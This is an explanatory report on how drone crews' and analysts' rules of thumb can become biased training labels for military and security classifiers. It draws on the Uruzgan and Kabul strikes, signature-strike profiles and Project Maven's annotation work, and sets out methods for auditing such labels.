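# How analysts' rules of thumb become training labels for military and security classifiers

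## Labels, proxies and the five places where a rule of thumb can enter

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a category or a score to a person, an object or an event. Armed forces use classifiers to pick out vehicles in drone video and to sort intelligence reports. Police forces use them to rank people or places by expected crime, and border agencies use them to decide which travellers to inspect more closely. To train most classifiers, developers collect past cases, attach an answer to each one, and run a program that adjusts the model until its outputs match the answers. Each answer is called a label, and the person who attaches it is called an annotator.

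In security work, a training label often starts as somebody's judgement. A drone operator, intelligence analyst, police officer or visa clerk has to decide about a stranger on little information, and falls back on rules of thumb, or heuristics. These are informal cues such as "they wrap things in their clothes, so they are hiding weapons", and only some of them have a basis in experience. Once the judgement is recorded in a database, developers can use it as a label, and a cue that one crew used on one afternoon can then affect how a machine sorts thousands of people. Auditing such a classifier means tracing its output back to the original judgement and asking what that judgement was based on.

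### An invented example

Suppose an analyst watches a month of video in which 1,000 motorcyclists approach a road checkpoint. The analyst is looking for couriers who carry messages for an armed group, and uses the rule of thumb that a rider who turns back before the checkpoint is a courier. The analyst labels the 100 riders who turn back "courier" and the other 900 "not a courier".

A developer then trains a classifier on the file, which holds a few features, or measured inputs, for each rider: the hour, the speed, the number of passengers, and whether the motorcycle turned round. Training starts with arbitrary weights on these features. The program computes a score for each rider, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this many times. Hour and speed help a little, but turning round matches the label every time, so that feature ends up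 with nearly all the weight. When the developer tests the model on another 1,000 riders, labelled by the same analyst using the same rule, it agrees with every label.

Ten of the first 1,000 riders were couriers. Four of them turned back and six rode straight through. The other 96 riders who turned back had forgotten their papers, or saw the queue and gave up. The analyst could not see any of this and it is not in the file, so training cannot adjust the weights to reflect it. The model learns to flag the 96 and clear the six. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) made the same point about hiring software to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, saying that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". If an employer has consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges, software trained on those decisions may learn to reject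 them too.

### Base rate, false alarm rate and hit rate

Three figures describe how the checkpoint classifier does against the facts. The base rate is the share of the population that truly belongs to the category, here 10 riders in 1,000, or 1%. The false alarm rate is the share of people outside the category whom the classifier flags: 96 of 990, or 9.7%. The hit rate is the share of flagged people who do belong, 4 of 100, or 4%. (Some fields use "hit rate" for the share of real couriers found, which would be 4 of 10, so it is worth checking which one a document means.)

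The analyst's rule carries some information, since a rider who turns back is four times as likely to be a courier as a rider picked at random. A cue like this can therefore seem reliable to the people who use it even when it is wrong 96 times in 100.

Even a much better test has this problem when the base rate is low. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the US government, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 20 of whom (0.2%) are serious security violators. A test that catches 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 of the other 9,980, a false alarm rate of about 16%. Only about 1% of the people flagged would be violators, which is the hit rate, and the council assumed a more accurate test than it thought polygraphs could be in the field. The hit rate also depends heavily on who takes the test. In another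 of the council's examples, 81% of the people flagged are guilty when half of those tested are guilty, but only 0.4% are when the same test is given to a group with one guilty person in 1,000. A hit rate measured on suspects therefore does not predict the hit rate among all the phone users in a province.

All three figures require a reference outcome, a fact established later and independently of the analyst's suspicion, such as a message found in a saddlebag. Scored against the analyst's own labels, the checkpoint classifier has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero.

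### What a picture can show

Training files record two kinds of label in the same way. Some labels name things an annotator can see, such as a truck or a person lying down. A second annotator can check these against the same frame, and a sharper image will often settle a disagreement. Other labels name a status or an intention, such as combatant, courier, likely offender or dishonest traveller. The frame doesn't show whether these are correct, and often no later event does either, because the person is dead, went home or never came to anyone's attention again.

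Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the terms "construct" and "proxy" from the social sciences. A construct is an abstract quality that cannot be observed directly, such as social and economic position. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for it, such as income. One of their cases is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. They also point out that even measuring a person's height involves decisions, such as how to account for shoes or a wheelchair. Labelling something a "truck" therefore also takes some judgement, though far less than labelling someone a "combatant".

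The annotator may also have known things that are not in the file. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the information a model receives from the context that only the human decision-maker has, such as what a social worker hears on the telephone. If the checkpoint analyst had labelled one rider a courier because of an intercepted radio call, the model would have had to fit that label using only hour, speed and passengers.

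Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it claims to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence, most of which also apply to security labels. Face validity, meaning that a label looks plausible, is weak evidence on its own, since analysts keep using a rule of thumb because it looks plausible. Content validity means that the measure covers everything it is supposed to and nothing else. The checkpoint rule fails this test because it misses couriers who ride through. Convergent validity, or agreement with another measure, is good evidence only if somebody has already validated the other measure. COMPAS scores would probably agree with any other score that relies on arrests, just as two analysts who share a rule of thumb will agree with each other.

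A measure has discriminant validity if it hasn't accidentally captured something else. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs, on the assumption that the costliest patients were the neediest. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model they made up only 18% of those chosen. A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts related facts that weren't used to make it. For the word "courier", those facts might be messages recovered later from riders whom guards had searched at random.

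A measure should also be reliable, meaning that similar cases get similar answers. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found a failure of this kind in a dataset that political scientists had built from news reports of violence in Pakistan. Six nearly identical reports describe security forces destroying or bombing the hideouts or houses of militants, suspected militants or outlaws. None mentions a casualty or an exchange of fire. Three are labelled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on non-state combatants. The language model they tested labelled all six as attacks on combatants, so a standard score would count three errors against it, even though the inconsistency is in the dataset's labels. The three reports that the dataset labels as attacks on combatants all mention aircraft, and the other three do not. Perhaps the original coders judged who the victims were by the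 weapon used, but six cases are too few to be sure.

### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Jacobs and Wallach begin with height measured by a ruler, where each reading equals the true height plus an error. If the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their heights, men by more, and averaging a million profiles does not remove the overstatement.

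The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose a careless annotator flips each label with probability *p*, regardless of what the case looks like, and let *s* be the share of couriers among riders of a given kind. The share labelled "courier" is then *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*s*. As long as *p* is below one half, this rises with *s*, so the kinds of rider most likely to be couriers still have the highest labelled shares. With *p* at 0.3, a kind of rider with a true share of 80% has a labelled share of 62%, and a kind with 20% has 38%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result that, with *K* categories and enough data, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy if the chance of a random wrong label stays below (*K* − 1)/*K*.

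That limit leaves room for many errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one, and it still scored above 90%. If the random labels spread evenly, a picture of a seven is labelled "seven" about 11 times in 101 and each other digit about 10 times, and that narrow lead is enough for the network to learn the right answer. Training with this much noise requires a larger training set. Random errors can also swamp a rare category. If a tenth of the true answers at the checkpoint are flipped, 9 couriers and 99 innocent riders are labelled "courier". The ranking survives, but about eleven in twelve riders on the list of "couriers" are innocent.

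A rule of thumb produces a different kind of error, because it mislabels the same sort of person every time. Among riders who turn back, only 4% are couriers, but the rule labels all of them as couriers. Adding more footage labelled by the same rule only makes the model more confident. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls such systematic errors label bias, as opposed to label noise.

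Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared the effects of random and consistent labelling errors. They trained four models to outline brain tumours on scans and deliberately introduced errors into the training outlines. Large random distortions lowered the models' scores by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by the same five pixels lowered scores by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered the scores of three models by about 53%. But not every consistent error was so harmful. Cutting the left side off every tumour outline, which removed half of the tumour on average, lowered scores by only 5% to 8%.

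The harm from biased label errors also depends on whether the model can recognise members of the affected group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of one group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in datasets common in fairness research, leaving the test data alone. In an income dataset, they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners. The model's success rate at identifying high earners had been 8 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the gap grew to 21 points. The other columns in that dataset predicted a person's sex quite reliably. In an employment dataset whose columns revealed much less about ethnicity, the gap grew only from 5 points to 9, even when they reversed every favourable label in the group. Both this experiment and the tumour study used civilian data, so the size of the effect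 in a drone or phone-record classifier can only be inferred.

### Five points of entry

A rule of thumb can enter a classifier, or go unnoticed there, at five points. These points are the checklist for the cases in later sections.

1. The definition of the category. A project counts every military-age male in a compound as a combatant. (The phrase is a US military term for a man or youth who looks old enough to fight. It describes appearance and not legal status.)
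2. The choice of examples. All the training video comes from villages that crews already suspected.
3. The annotator's judgement. An annotator marks a man as armed because he keeps one arm close to his body.
4. The choice of features. The file records how many phone masts a person's phone connected to and leaves out that he drives a taxi.
5. The yardstick. The developer reports 95% accuracy, measured against labels from the same analysts who supplied the training data.

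Barocas and Selbst described close equivalents of the first four in hiring. An employer must first decide what a "good" employee is, and reasonable people will disagree. The records may contain few members of some groups, and past managers may have underrated them. The available details may suit some applicants better than others. A university's reputation, for example, is a poor measure of skill for people who rarely get to attend prestigious universities. A useful feature can also indicate race. The firm Evolv found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of who would quit, but dropped it because neighbourhoods are segregated.

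In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) warn against using age, gender or race as proxies for combatant status. They add that a dataset can record past targeting accurately and still mislead if forces watched some places more than others and therefore struck them more often. Police and border data have a related problem called selective labels, in which officers learn the outcome only for people they chose to stop, search or refuse.

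Unlike the other entry points, a poor evaluation method may add no rule of thumb to the model, but it hides those that entered elsewhere. Barocas (2019) notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on tainted examples score well on standard evaluations because the test answers are tainted in the same way. Auditors benefit from checking the evaluation method early, because every other reported figure depends on it. Fixing one entry point also leaves the others unchanged. For example, even careful new annotators will reproduce a bad definition.

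### Three grades of evidence

Outsiders can check some claims about these systems much better than others, so this report describes claims as documented, reported or inferred. A documented claim is shown in a released record, such as a transcript, manual or court file. A reported claim comes from what sources have told journalists or researchers. An inferred claim follows by reasoning from other facts.

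The full chain runs from a cue to a recorded judgement, a label in a training file, a trained model, and a decision that somebody based on the model's output. Very few military or security systems seem to have a public record of the whole chain, though this is an inference from the cases that have come to light. Blanchard and Bruun list proprietary software and a lack of transparency about data practices among the things that make such systems hard to scrutinise, but they give no count of systems. Usually only one end of the chain is on record. The transcript of a drone crew's talk before the 2010 Uruzgan strike in Afghanistan documents cues but does not link them to any training set. Slides about SKYNET, a US programme that scored phone users in Pakistan, document features and a model but contain little about how analysts had first judged the people used as examples. A conclusion about a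 whole chain can have no better grade than its weakest link, so a finding that connects a documented cue to a documented model only by a plausible guess is graded as inferred.

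## Writing down the rules of thumb that drone crews use

The cues that operators rely on are easiest to document when someone has recorded the operators talking as they work. On 21 February 2010, two American helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator drone crew and a ground commander mistook the passengers for Taliban fighters. The passengers were villagers, including shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments, and families visiting relatives. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) published the official record of what the crew said, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation adds about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews. According to *The Compliance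 Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), these files are the only public record of a drone crew at work during a live operation.

A US special forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack it, and a gunship then found the vehicles five or six kilometres away. The Predator crew, at an air base in Nevada, was a pilot, a sensor operator who worked the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage and typed their observations into a chat room. The pilot passed information by radio to an air controller beside the ground commander. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the video. The controller had said "those vehicles are bad" before the drone arrived, but he still needed positive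 identification, or PID. The rules defined PID as reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military target, but the crew mostly used the term to mean seeing weapons.

### Six cues from Uruzgan

At 5.29 a.m. the sensor operator remarked that the men in the pickup all had a cold spot on the chest. The pilot answered that people there had lately been wrapping things in their clothes "so you can't PID [positively identify] it". He had inferred from the cold spots that the men were hiding weapons. The spots more likely came from thick or loose clothing worn on a February morning, which hides body heat from a thermal camera because the camera registers the outermost surface, though this is an inference. Holder concludes that the passengers had no weapons and that the crew and screeners were mistaken about the few rifles they reported.

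The pilot's rule had some basis in experience. The sensor operator recalled a strike a couple of weeks earlier in which a crew had watched men for hours without seeing a rifle, and photographs of the dead had then, by his account, shown plenty. But the crew went further and treated the absence of visible weapons as suspicious, which cannot be right if visible weapons are suspicious too. Let *H* mean that a man is armed and *E* that the camera shows a weapon. Then

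P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

If seeing a weapon raises the probability that a man is armed, seeing none must lower it, because the starting probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. Suppose half the men in such trucks are armed, and the camera shows a weapon on one armed man in five and never on an unarmed man. When it shows no weapon, the probability that a man is armed falls from 50% to 44%. The drop is small because the camera misses the weapons on four armed men in five.

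A little after 6.17 a.m., the coordinator pointed out an infrared spot in the back of a truck, and the sensor operator said, "It's all their guns." The trucks were heavily laden, but there were no guns in them. An hour earlier, the same operator had said that a possible rifle was "maybe just a warm spot from where he was sitting", according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed newspaper account of the strike. He had also said that he could make out a rifle only when someone moved it, slung it over a shoulder or fired it.

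**Dawn prayer.** When the passengers got out to pray, the sensor operator said "that's what they do", meaning the Taliban, and the coordinator predicted "something nefarious". The passengers were saying the first of the five daily prayers, which devout Muslims say whether or not they are about to fight. A cue helps identify fighters only if it is more common among them than among other travellers, and dawn prayer can hardly have been. This crew was not alone in treating it as a warning sign. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's essay in Geographical Imaginations based on the investigation files, quotes the chief screener, who told McHale's team that "we are taught that they do this before an attack".

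**A child who helps load a car.** At 5.37 a.m. the screeners reported a child helping men to load one of the vehicles. The pilot responded that assisting a military-age male "means he's guilty". But children help their families pack, and there were children on board, as many as four of them under six. The wording of the pilot's response is slightly uncertain. In the excerpts published by the campaigner David Swanson, the pilot says "listing the MAM" (military-age male) where Holder has "assisting". The screeners' message, which mentioned a child "assisting", supports Holder's reading.

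**Driving at night.** Two drivers flashed their headlights at each other in the dark. Afghan soldiers with the special forces said nobody came down from that area at night with lights on, and that they had seen fighters bring in reinforcements that way. An army officer later recalled wondering why 20 military-age males would be "collecting each other" at 5 a.m., and thinking the only possible reason was the arrival of US troops. The travellers had in fact agreed to meet before dawn because they had a long drive to the main highway.

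When a third vehicle joined the first two, the coordinator called it "guilty by association", and the group was then called a "convoy". The air controller told McHale that in such a poor area, people with vehicles were either Taliban or supported by them. Most of the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

The travellers feared the Taliban, which gave them a reason to drive as a group and, Holder adds, to travel in darkness. That fear probably also explains the men who seemed to stand guard at stops, whom the crew called "lookouts". Treating these cues as separate evidence counts one fact several times. The crew also misinterpreted many things they had described correctly, such as people praying and the vehicles travelling together.

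Some of the crew's terms contained an inference. Within minutes of arriving, the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". In testimony that Gregory quotes in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, he later explained that this meant moving differently from the "random manner" one would expect of normal civilians. Nobody had written down how normal civilians drive in those mountains. When the vehicles turned west, away from Khod, the crew wondered whether they were "flanking" (circling round to attack). The chief screener wrote that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking", but the pilot never passed this on. One investigator estimated that the vehicles were about 5½ km away at the first sighting and 15 km away when the helicopters struck. The crew had seen a possible attack both when the vehicles drove towards the soldiers and when they drove away.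 When asked what the travellers could have done to prevent the strike, the controller said they could have "travelled north".

### How "children" became "adolescents"

A label can change between the person who makes it and the person who acts on it, as the screeners' calls did. At 5.36 a.m. the screeners reported "at least one child", and two minutes later "two children". The sensor operator swore and said he doubted that anyone had "kids out at this hour". The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles, then radioed the controller that there were "two possible children". None of the chat messages that an intelligence sergeant later read into the record contained the word "possible", though he may not have read them word for word, and he still said that everything had been "possible" before the strike. The pilot told McHale that when a screener reported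 something the crew was unsure of, the crew would pass it on as a "possible".

Two hours later the pilot radioed a fuller count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested about twelve, the pilot reported "early teens", and the screeners agreed to "adolescents" and then reduced the count to one. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous". The exchange took about two minutes, and Holder points out that nothing on the ground had changed during it.

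Reports of weapons became more definite as they were passed along. At 5.36 a.m. the log at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar recorded positive identification of 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons", although the Predator crew had reported nothing more definite than a "possible rifle". An hour later the helicopter crews were discussing trucks with "heavy weapons", but the Predator crew never identified any. A developer's labels would therefore depend on which record they were copied from. An auditor who received only the headquarters log would find armed men and no uncertainty, even though the screeners had reported children in their chat.

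What viewers saw also depended on the sensor operator's decision to follow the pickup, whose exposed passengers were all male. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, and viewers could see them only when they got out. Even then the picture was poor. A military lawyer in Kandahar reasoned that if screeners could recognise a child in such a blurred image, the child must be quite young. He saw no hostile act or intent in the video and advised against an airstrike, but the ground commander, who did not know about this discussion, had the helicopters attack.

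McHale's investigation blamed the crew for much of this. U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) that drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also faulted the command posts and ordered standard terminology for stressful operations. A separate Air Force inquiry, however, concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly in reporting positions and leaving the ground commander to decide whether the vehicles were flanking or fleeing.

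### Signature strikes and military-age males

The Uruzgan crew improvised most of their profile during the morning. US officials have described profiles for strikes in Pakistan and Yemen that existed in advance. A signature strike is an attack on people whose identity is unknown but whose behaviour matches such a profile, or signature. ProPublica collected the criteria that officials had given to journalists and others between 2008 and 2013, mostly anonymously, so these criteria are reported and not documented. Some describe conduct that is hard to explain innocently, such as assembling a car bomb. Others, closer to the cues in Uruzgan, include convoys with "the characteristics" of fugitive leaders, large groups of armed men, and armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, gave that last example on the record.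 Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as a male between 20 and 40, which would cover a large share of the men in any village.

Officials defended the strikes, saying they rested on days of surveillance and other intelligence, and that strikes in Yemen fell under stricter rules that required a plot against Americans. Without the files, outsiders cannot tell how often analysts relied on a single crude cue. Carrying a rifle would be a weak cue in much of the region; the lawyer in Kandahar told McHale that in Afghanistan "everybody has a weapon".

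The category of military-age male is older than drones. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, traces it to Vietnam, where helicopter pilots, as Colin Powell recalled, would fire in front of a suspicious peasant and treat any movement as hostile intent. Zenko found no definition of the term in military doctrine, and the people who use it disagree about whom it covers. The air controller in Uruzgan thought it could include a boy of 13. Shoker (2018), in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, puts the threshold at 16, and soldiers in parts of Afghanistan took biometric scans of "fighting-age" males from 15 to 70. Two annotators could therefore disagree about a boy of 14 even if they knew his age. McHale recommended banning the term because it "implies that all adult males are combatants", and General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander, agreed. The journalist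 Nick Turse found it still in use in 2013.

How officials count the dead is also disputed. In 2012 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. An intelligence community source later told reporters much the same. In a 2013 statement that Airwars quotes, the government denied that it deemed every military-age male near a target to be a combatant, but a single exception would make that denial true. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, repeated the denial in 2016 while explaining how officials choose targets. Savage (2016), in *Brian Egan's ASIL speech and questions about rules for drone strikes*, noted that it left open which standard officials used to assess the dead afterwards. The law of war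 presumes a person of doubtful status to be a civilian, as The Intercept's *American drone assassinations may violate international law, experts say* (2015) explains.

The counting rule matters to an auditor as much as the targeting rule, because the count may be the only outcome on file. As an invented example, suppose strikes kill 100 men, of whom 30 were combatants, and later intelligence clears 10 of the other 70. If officials count the remaining 90 as combatants, the file will show that the profile was right about 90 men, when it was right about only 30. A classifier trained on that file would learn that the profile is nearly always right. The counting rule has been reported, but it is disputed.

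### Kabul, and how typical such errors are

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. Observers had followed a car for eight hours and wrongly concluded that it was an imminent threat to US forces at the airport. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of a classified report, attributes the mistake to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The investigator interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and found no violation of law. He also stressed the pressure on those involved, three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 other people.

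The summary mentions the "observed movement of the vehicle and occupants" but doesn't describe which movements seemed suspicious. An auditor can list the cues for Uruzgan, but for Kabul can record only that observers misread behaviour and that the department recommended procedures against confirmation bias.

Two disasters cannot show how common such errors are. For a 2021 New York Times investigation, the journalist Azmat Khan drew on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. She describes familiar misreadings, such as operators mistaking people running to help at a bombed site for fighters, and men on motorcycles for an attack in formation. The Intercept published a military record about a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018. Observers had counted only "adult males" getting into a vehicle, but a review after the strike concluded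 that one of them was a woman with a child.

Such cases show that the Uruzgan errors were not unique, but not how often such errors occur. Casualty files usually begin with an allegation, so they leave out strikes that nobody reported and strikes that commanders called off. Holder also cautions against generalising from Uruzgan, although he thinks it telling that the investigators treated much of the crew's reasoning as normal practice.

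### When an operator's eye deserves trust

The same gap in the record is also a reason to judge operators fairly, because investigators write up disasters while thousands of correct judgements never become public. The team in Uruzgan also had real grounds for fear. It had exchanged fire with the Taliban 22 times on its previous tour. The intercepted messages about an attack were real, and searchers in Khod found 100 sacks of fertiliser of the kind used in bombs and 1,000 machine-gun rounds. Experienced soldiers may also notice something important long before they can explain it.

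The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long taken opposite views of expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they jointly set out when to trust it. The setting must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast distant political events do not. People can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted.

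Drone surveillance only partly meets the first condition. Trucks look much the same from one day to the next, and so does a man lying on the ground. Even so, the Uruzgan crew argued for more than two hours about whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Suzuki, a Jeep or a Ford. The link between behaviour and intention is much less consistent. It varies from valley to valley, and fighters who learn which habits attract attention can change them. Crews also have a limited view, which an officer compared to looking through a "soda-straw". One scholar has put the video's sharpness, even at its highest magnification, close to the American legal threshold for blindness in drivers. Time in the field does not always help. Interviews with coalition troops suggested that newcomers often saw hostile intent in innocent acts, but that soldiers near the end of a tour became readier to use force when in doubt.

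Feedback is the weaker condition. Crews can get it quickly on a few questions. In Uruzgan, the crew saw women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Finding out whether a dead man was a fighter takes an investigation, which may never happen, and if officials count him as one by default, the feedback is wrong as well as late. Crews also learn least about the people they watch but don't strike. The sensor operator remembered the earlier strike because photographs had confirmed his suspicion, but he had no photographs of men with cold spots on their chests who drove home.

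Operators' judgement therefore deserves the most trust on things a clearer picture would settle, such as whether a truck or a child is present, and the least on status and intent. It also matters which operator an auditor relies on. The screeners, who had the same footage as the crew at slightly lower quality, reported children and doubted the flanking theory.

### Recording a cue

These records document the rules of thumb that operators used. No public record shows that anyone used the Uruzgan or Kabul footage as training data, although the Pentagon's Project Maven did train software on labelled drone video. An auditor can use these records to list cues to look for in a labelling guide, annotators' notes or a feature file.

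The list is most useful if every cue has the same kind of entry. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and the law of war, warns that analysts cannot tell from imagery exactly why people move as they do, and advises commanders to ask what else could explain an assessment and what other intelligence could disprove it. The template below adds the cue's source and its record of success. Only reference outcomes should count under "known outcomes", and an auditor who has none should write "unknown" instead of copying the crew's assessment.

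| Field | What to record | Entry for the cold spot |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who used the cue, when, in which record, and the grade of evidence | Predator pilot, 21 February 2010, official transcript; documented |
| Observation | What a second person could check in the same frame | A colder patch on the chests of men in a pickup, on infrared |
| Inference | What the operator concluded | The men are hiding weapons in their clothes |
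| Rival explanation | The best innocent account, and what would tell the two apart | Thick or loose clothing hides body heat; compare infrared images of men whom soldiers then searched |
| Known outcomes | Cases where the inference proved right, proved wrong, or remains unchecked | Right: none on record (the sensor operator recalled unseen weapons in an earlier strike, but no cold spots). Wrong: Uruzgan. Unknown: everyone whom crews watched and nobody searched |
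| Link to training data | Any labelling guide, dataset or feature that contains the cue | None public |

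## Checking labels drawn on images and video

A drone crew's cue can reach a classifier through the video, if someone later labels what the footage shows. Most of these labels name plain objects such as trucks, but the category list, the written instructions or the annotator's habits can bring in a judgement about status or intent.

### From a frame to a training example

The developer first writes a list of categories. If the list contains "person", "vehicle" and "weapon", annotators can only name objects, but if it separates "person" from "suspicious person", they have to judge every figure on the screen. Annotators who have no way of knowing whether someone is suspicious will rely on a cue. If the list has "adult male" but no "child", they have to label a twelve-year-old boy as a man or leave him unlabeled.

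Even a harmless category such as "bicycle" needs a definition. For *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha* (2019), Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues had people draw boxes round pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in public drone and ground-camera footage, then trained a detector on the results. The detector correctly found parked bicycles, but a test against the drone footage's original labels counted them as errors, because the people who first released that footage had labelled a bicycle only when someone was riding it.

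Annotators next receive written instructions. Nassar and colleagues told theirs to draw each box tightly, cover the whole object, leave out shadows and hidden parts, and stop at the edge of the picture. These rules all concern outlines. An instruction such as "mark a man as armed if he keeps one arm close to his body" would put a rule of thumb into thousands of labels at once, but an auditor could find it by reading the instructions. They are therefore worth requesting first, and in every version, because teams revise them as they go.

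When annotators draw the boxes, the risk is that outside information will bias them. A folder name like "Taliban convoy" creates expectations before they open the first frame, as do mission notes or a chat log in which the crew has already called someone a lookout.

Video often runs at 30 frames a second, and few projects pay people to draw a box on every frame. The annotator draws one on the first frame and another a second later, and software fills in the boxes between. If the left edge of the box is at pixel 100 on frame 0 and pixel 160 on frame 30, the software puts it at pixel 120 on frame 10. This works well for position but badly for judgements. Suppose an annotator thinks for a moment that a man is holding a rifle and selects "armed", and the software applies the label to the man's whole 30-second appearance. That one judgement produces 900 examples of an armed man, most of which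 show no rifle. A network can fit the ones without a rifle only by using what they do show, such as his walk, his clothes and his companions. If the developer then splits the frames at random between training and testing, the same man appears in both sets, and the model scores well by recognising him. An auditor should therefore count people and judgements rather than frames.

Finally, a reviewer accepts or corrects the labels. The review isn't independent if the reviewer can see the first annotator's answer, and a reviewer from the same unit may rely on the same cues. "Person" can turn into "suspicious person" at any of these steps. An auditor can find a change made in the category list or the instructions by reading them, but needs the annotation software's log to find one made later. The log should show who chose each label, on which frame, and what information was on the screen.

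### What Project Maven's annotators labelled

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to apply machine learning to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), ordered a labelling effort and asked for software to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. According to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, analysts had until then counted cars and people on screen and typed the totals into spreadsheets. By December, people had labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. If those figures were current, annotators would have had to label about 20,000 images a day to meet that goal, which would have left little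 time for doubtful cases.

Project Maven used at least two very different groups of annotators. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that preparing the data was "inherently governmental" and that a large group of analysts and engineers was doing it using a labelling company's services. Three months later Google, then a Maven contractor, sent wide-area overhead images to CrowdFlower, which splits work into small tasks for people online. The Intercept, which obtained emails about the arrangement, found that these workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects without knowing that the client was Google or that the work was for the military. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month, so labels from the start and end of that month may follow different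 rules.

These groups probably make different mistakes, though nobody has published a comparison. A gig worker who has never heard of Maven can't apply a drone crew's ideas about how the Taliban travel, but may be unable to tell a rifle from a shovel. An analyst who has watched such footage for years can recognise more objects but is more likely to apply a rule of thumb. An audit should therefore record which group produced each label.

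Only some of Maven's categories are public. Cukor said that the team was concentrating on 38 classes of objects, but the department's article does not list them. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* mentions people, vehicles and different types of building. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, writes that the software let the military "recognise enemy personnel and vehicles". This could mean that annotators labelled a "person" and an analyst decided afterwards that the person was an enemy, in which case the label was sound. It could also mean that annotators had to choose "enemy", a status that no image shows. The public record fits the first reading better, since every category that officials have named is a kind of object, but the full list, which could settle the question, is secret. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military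 Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, adds that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

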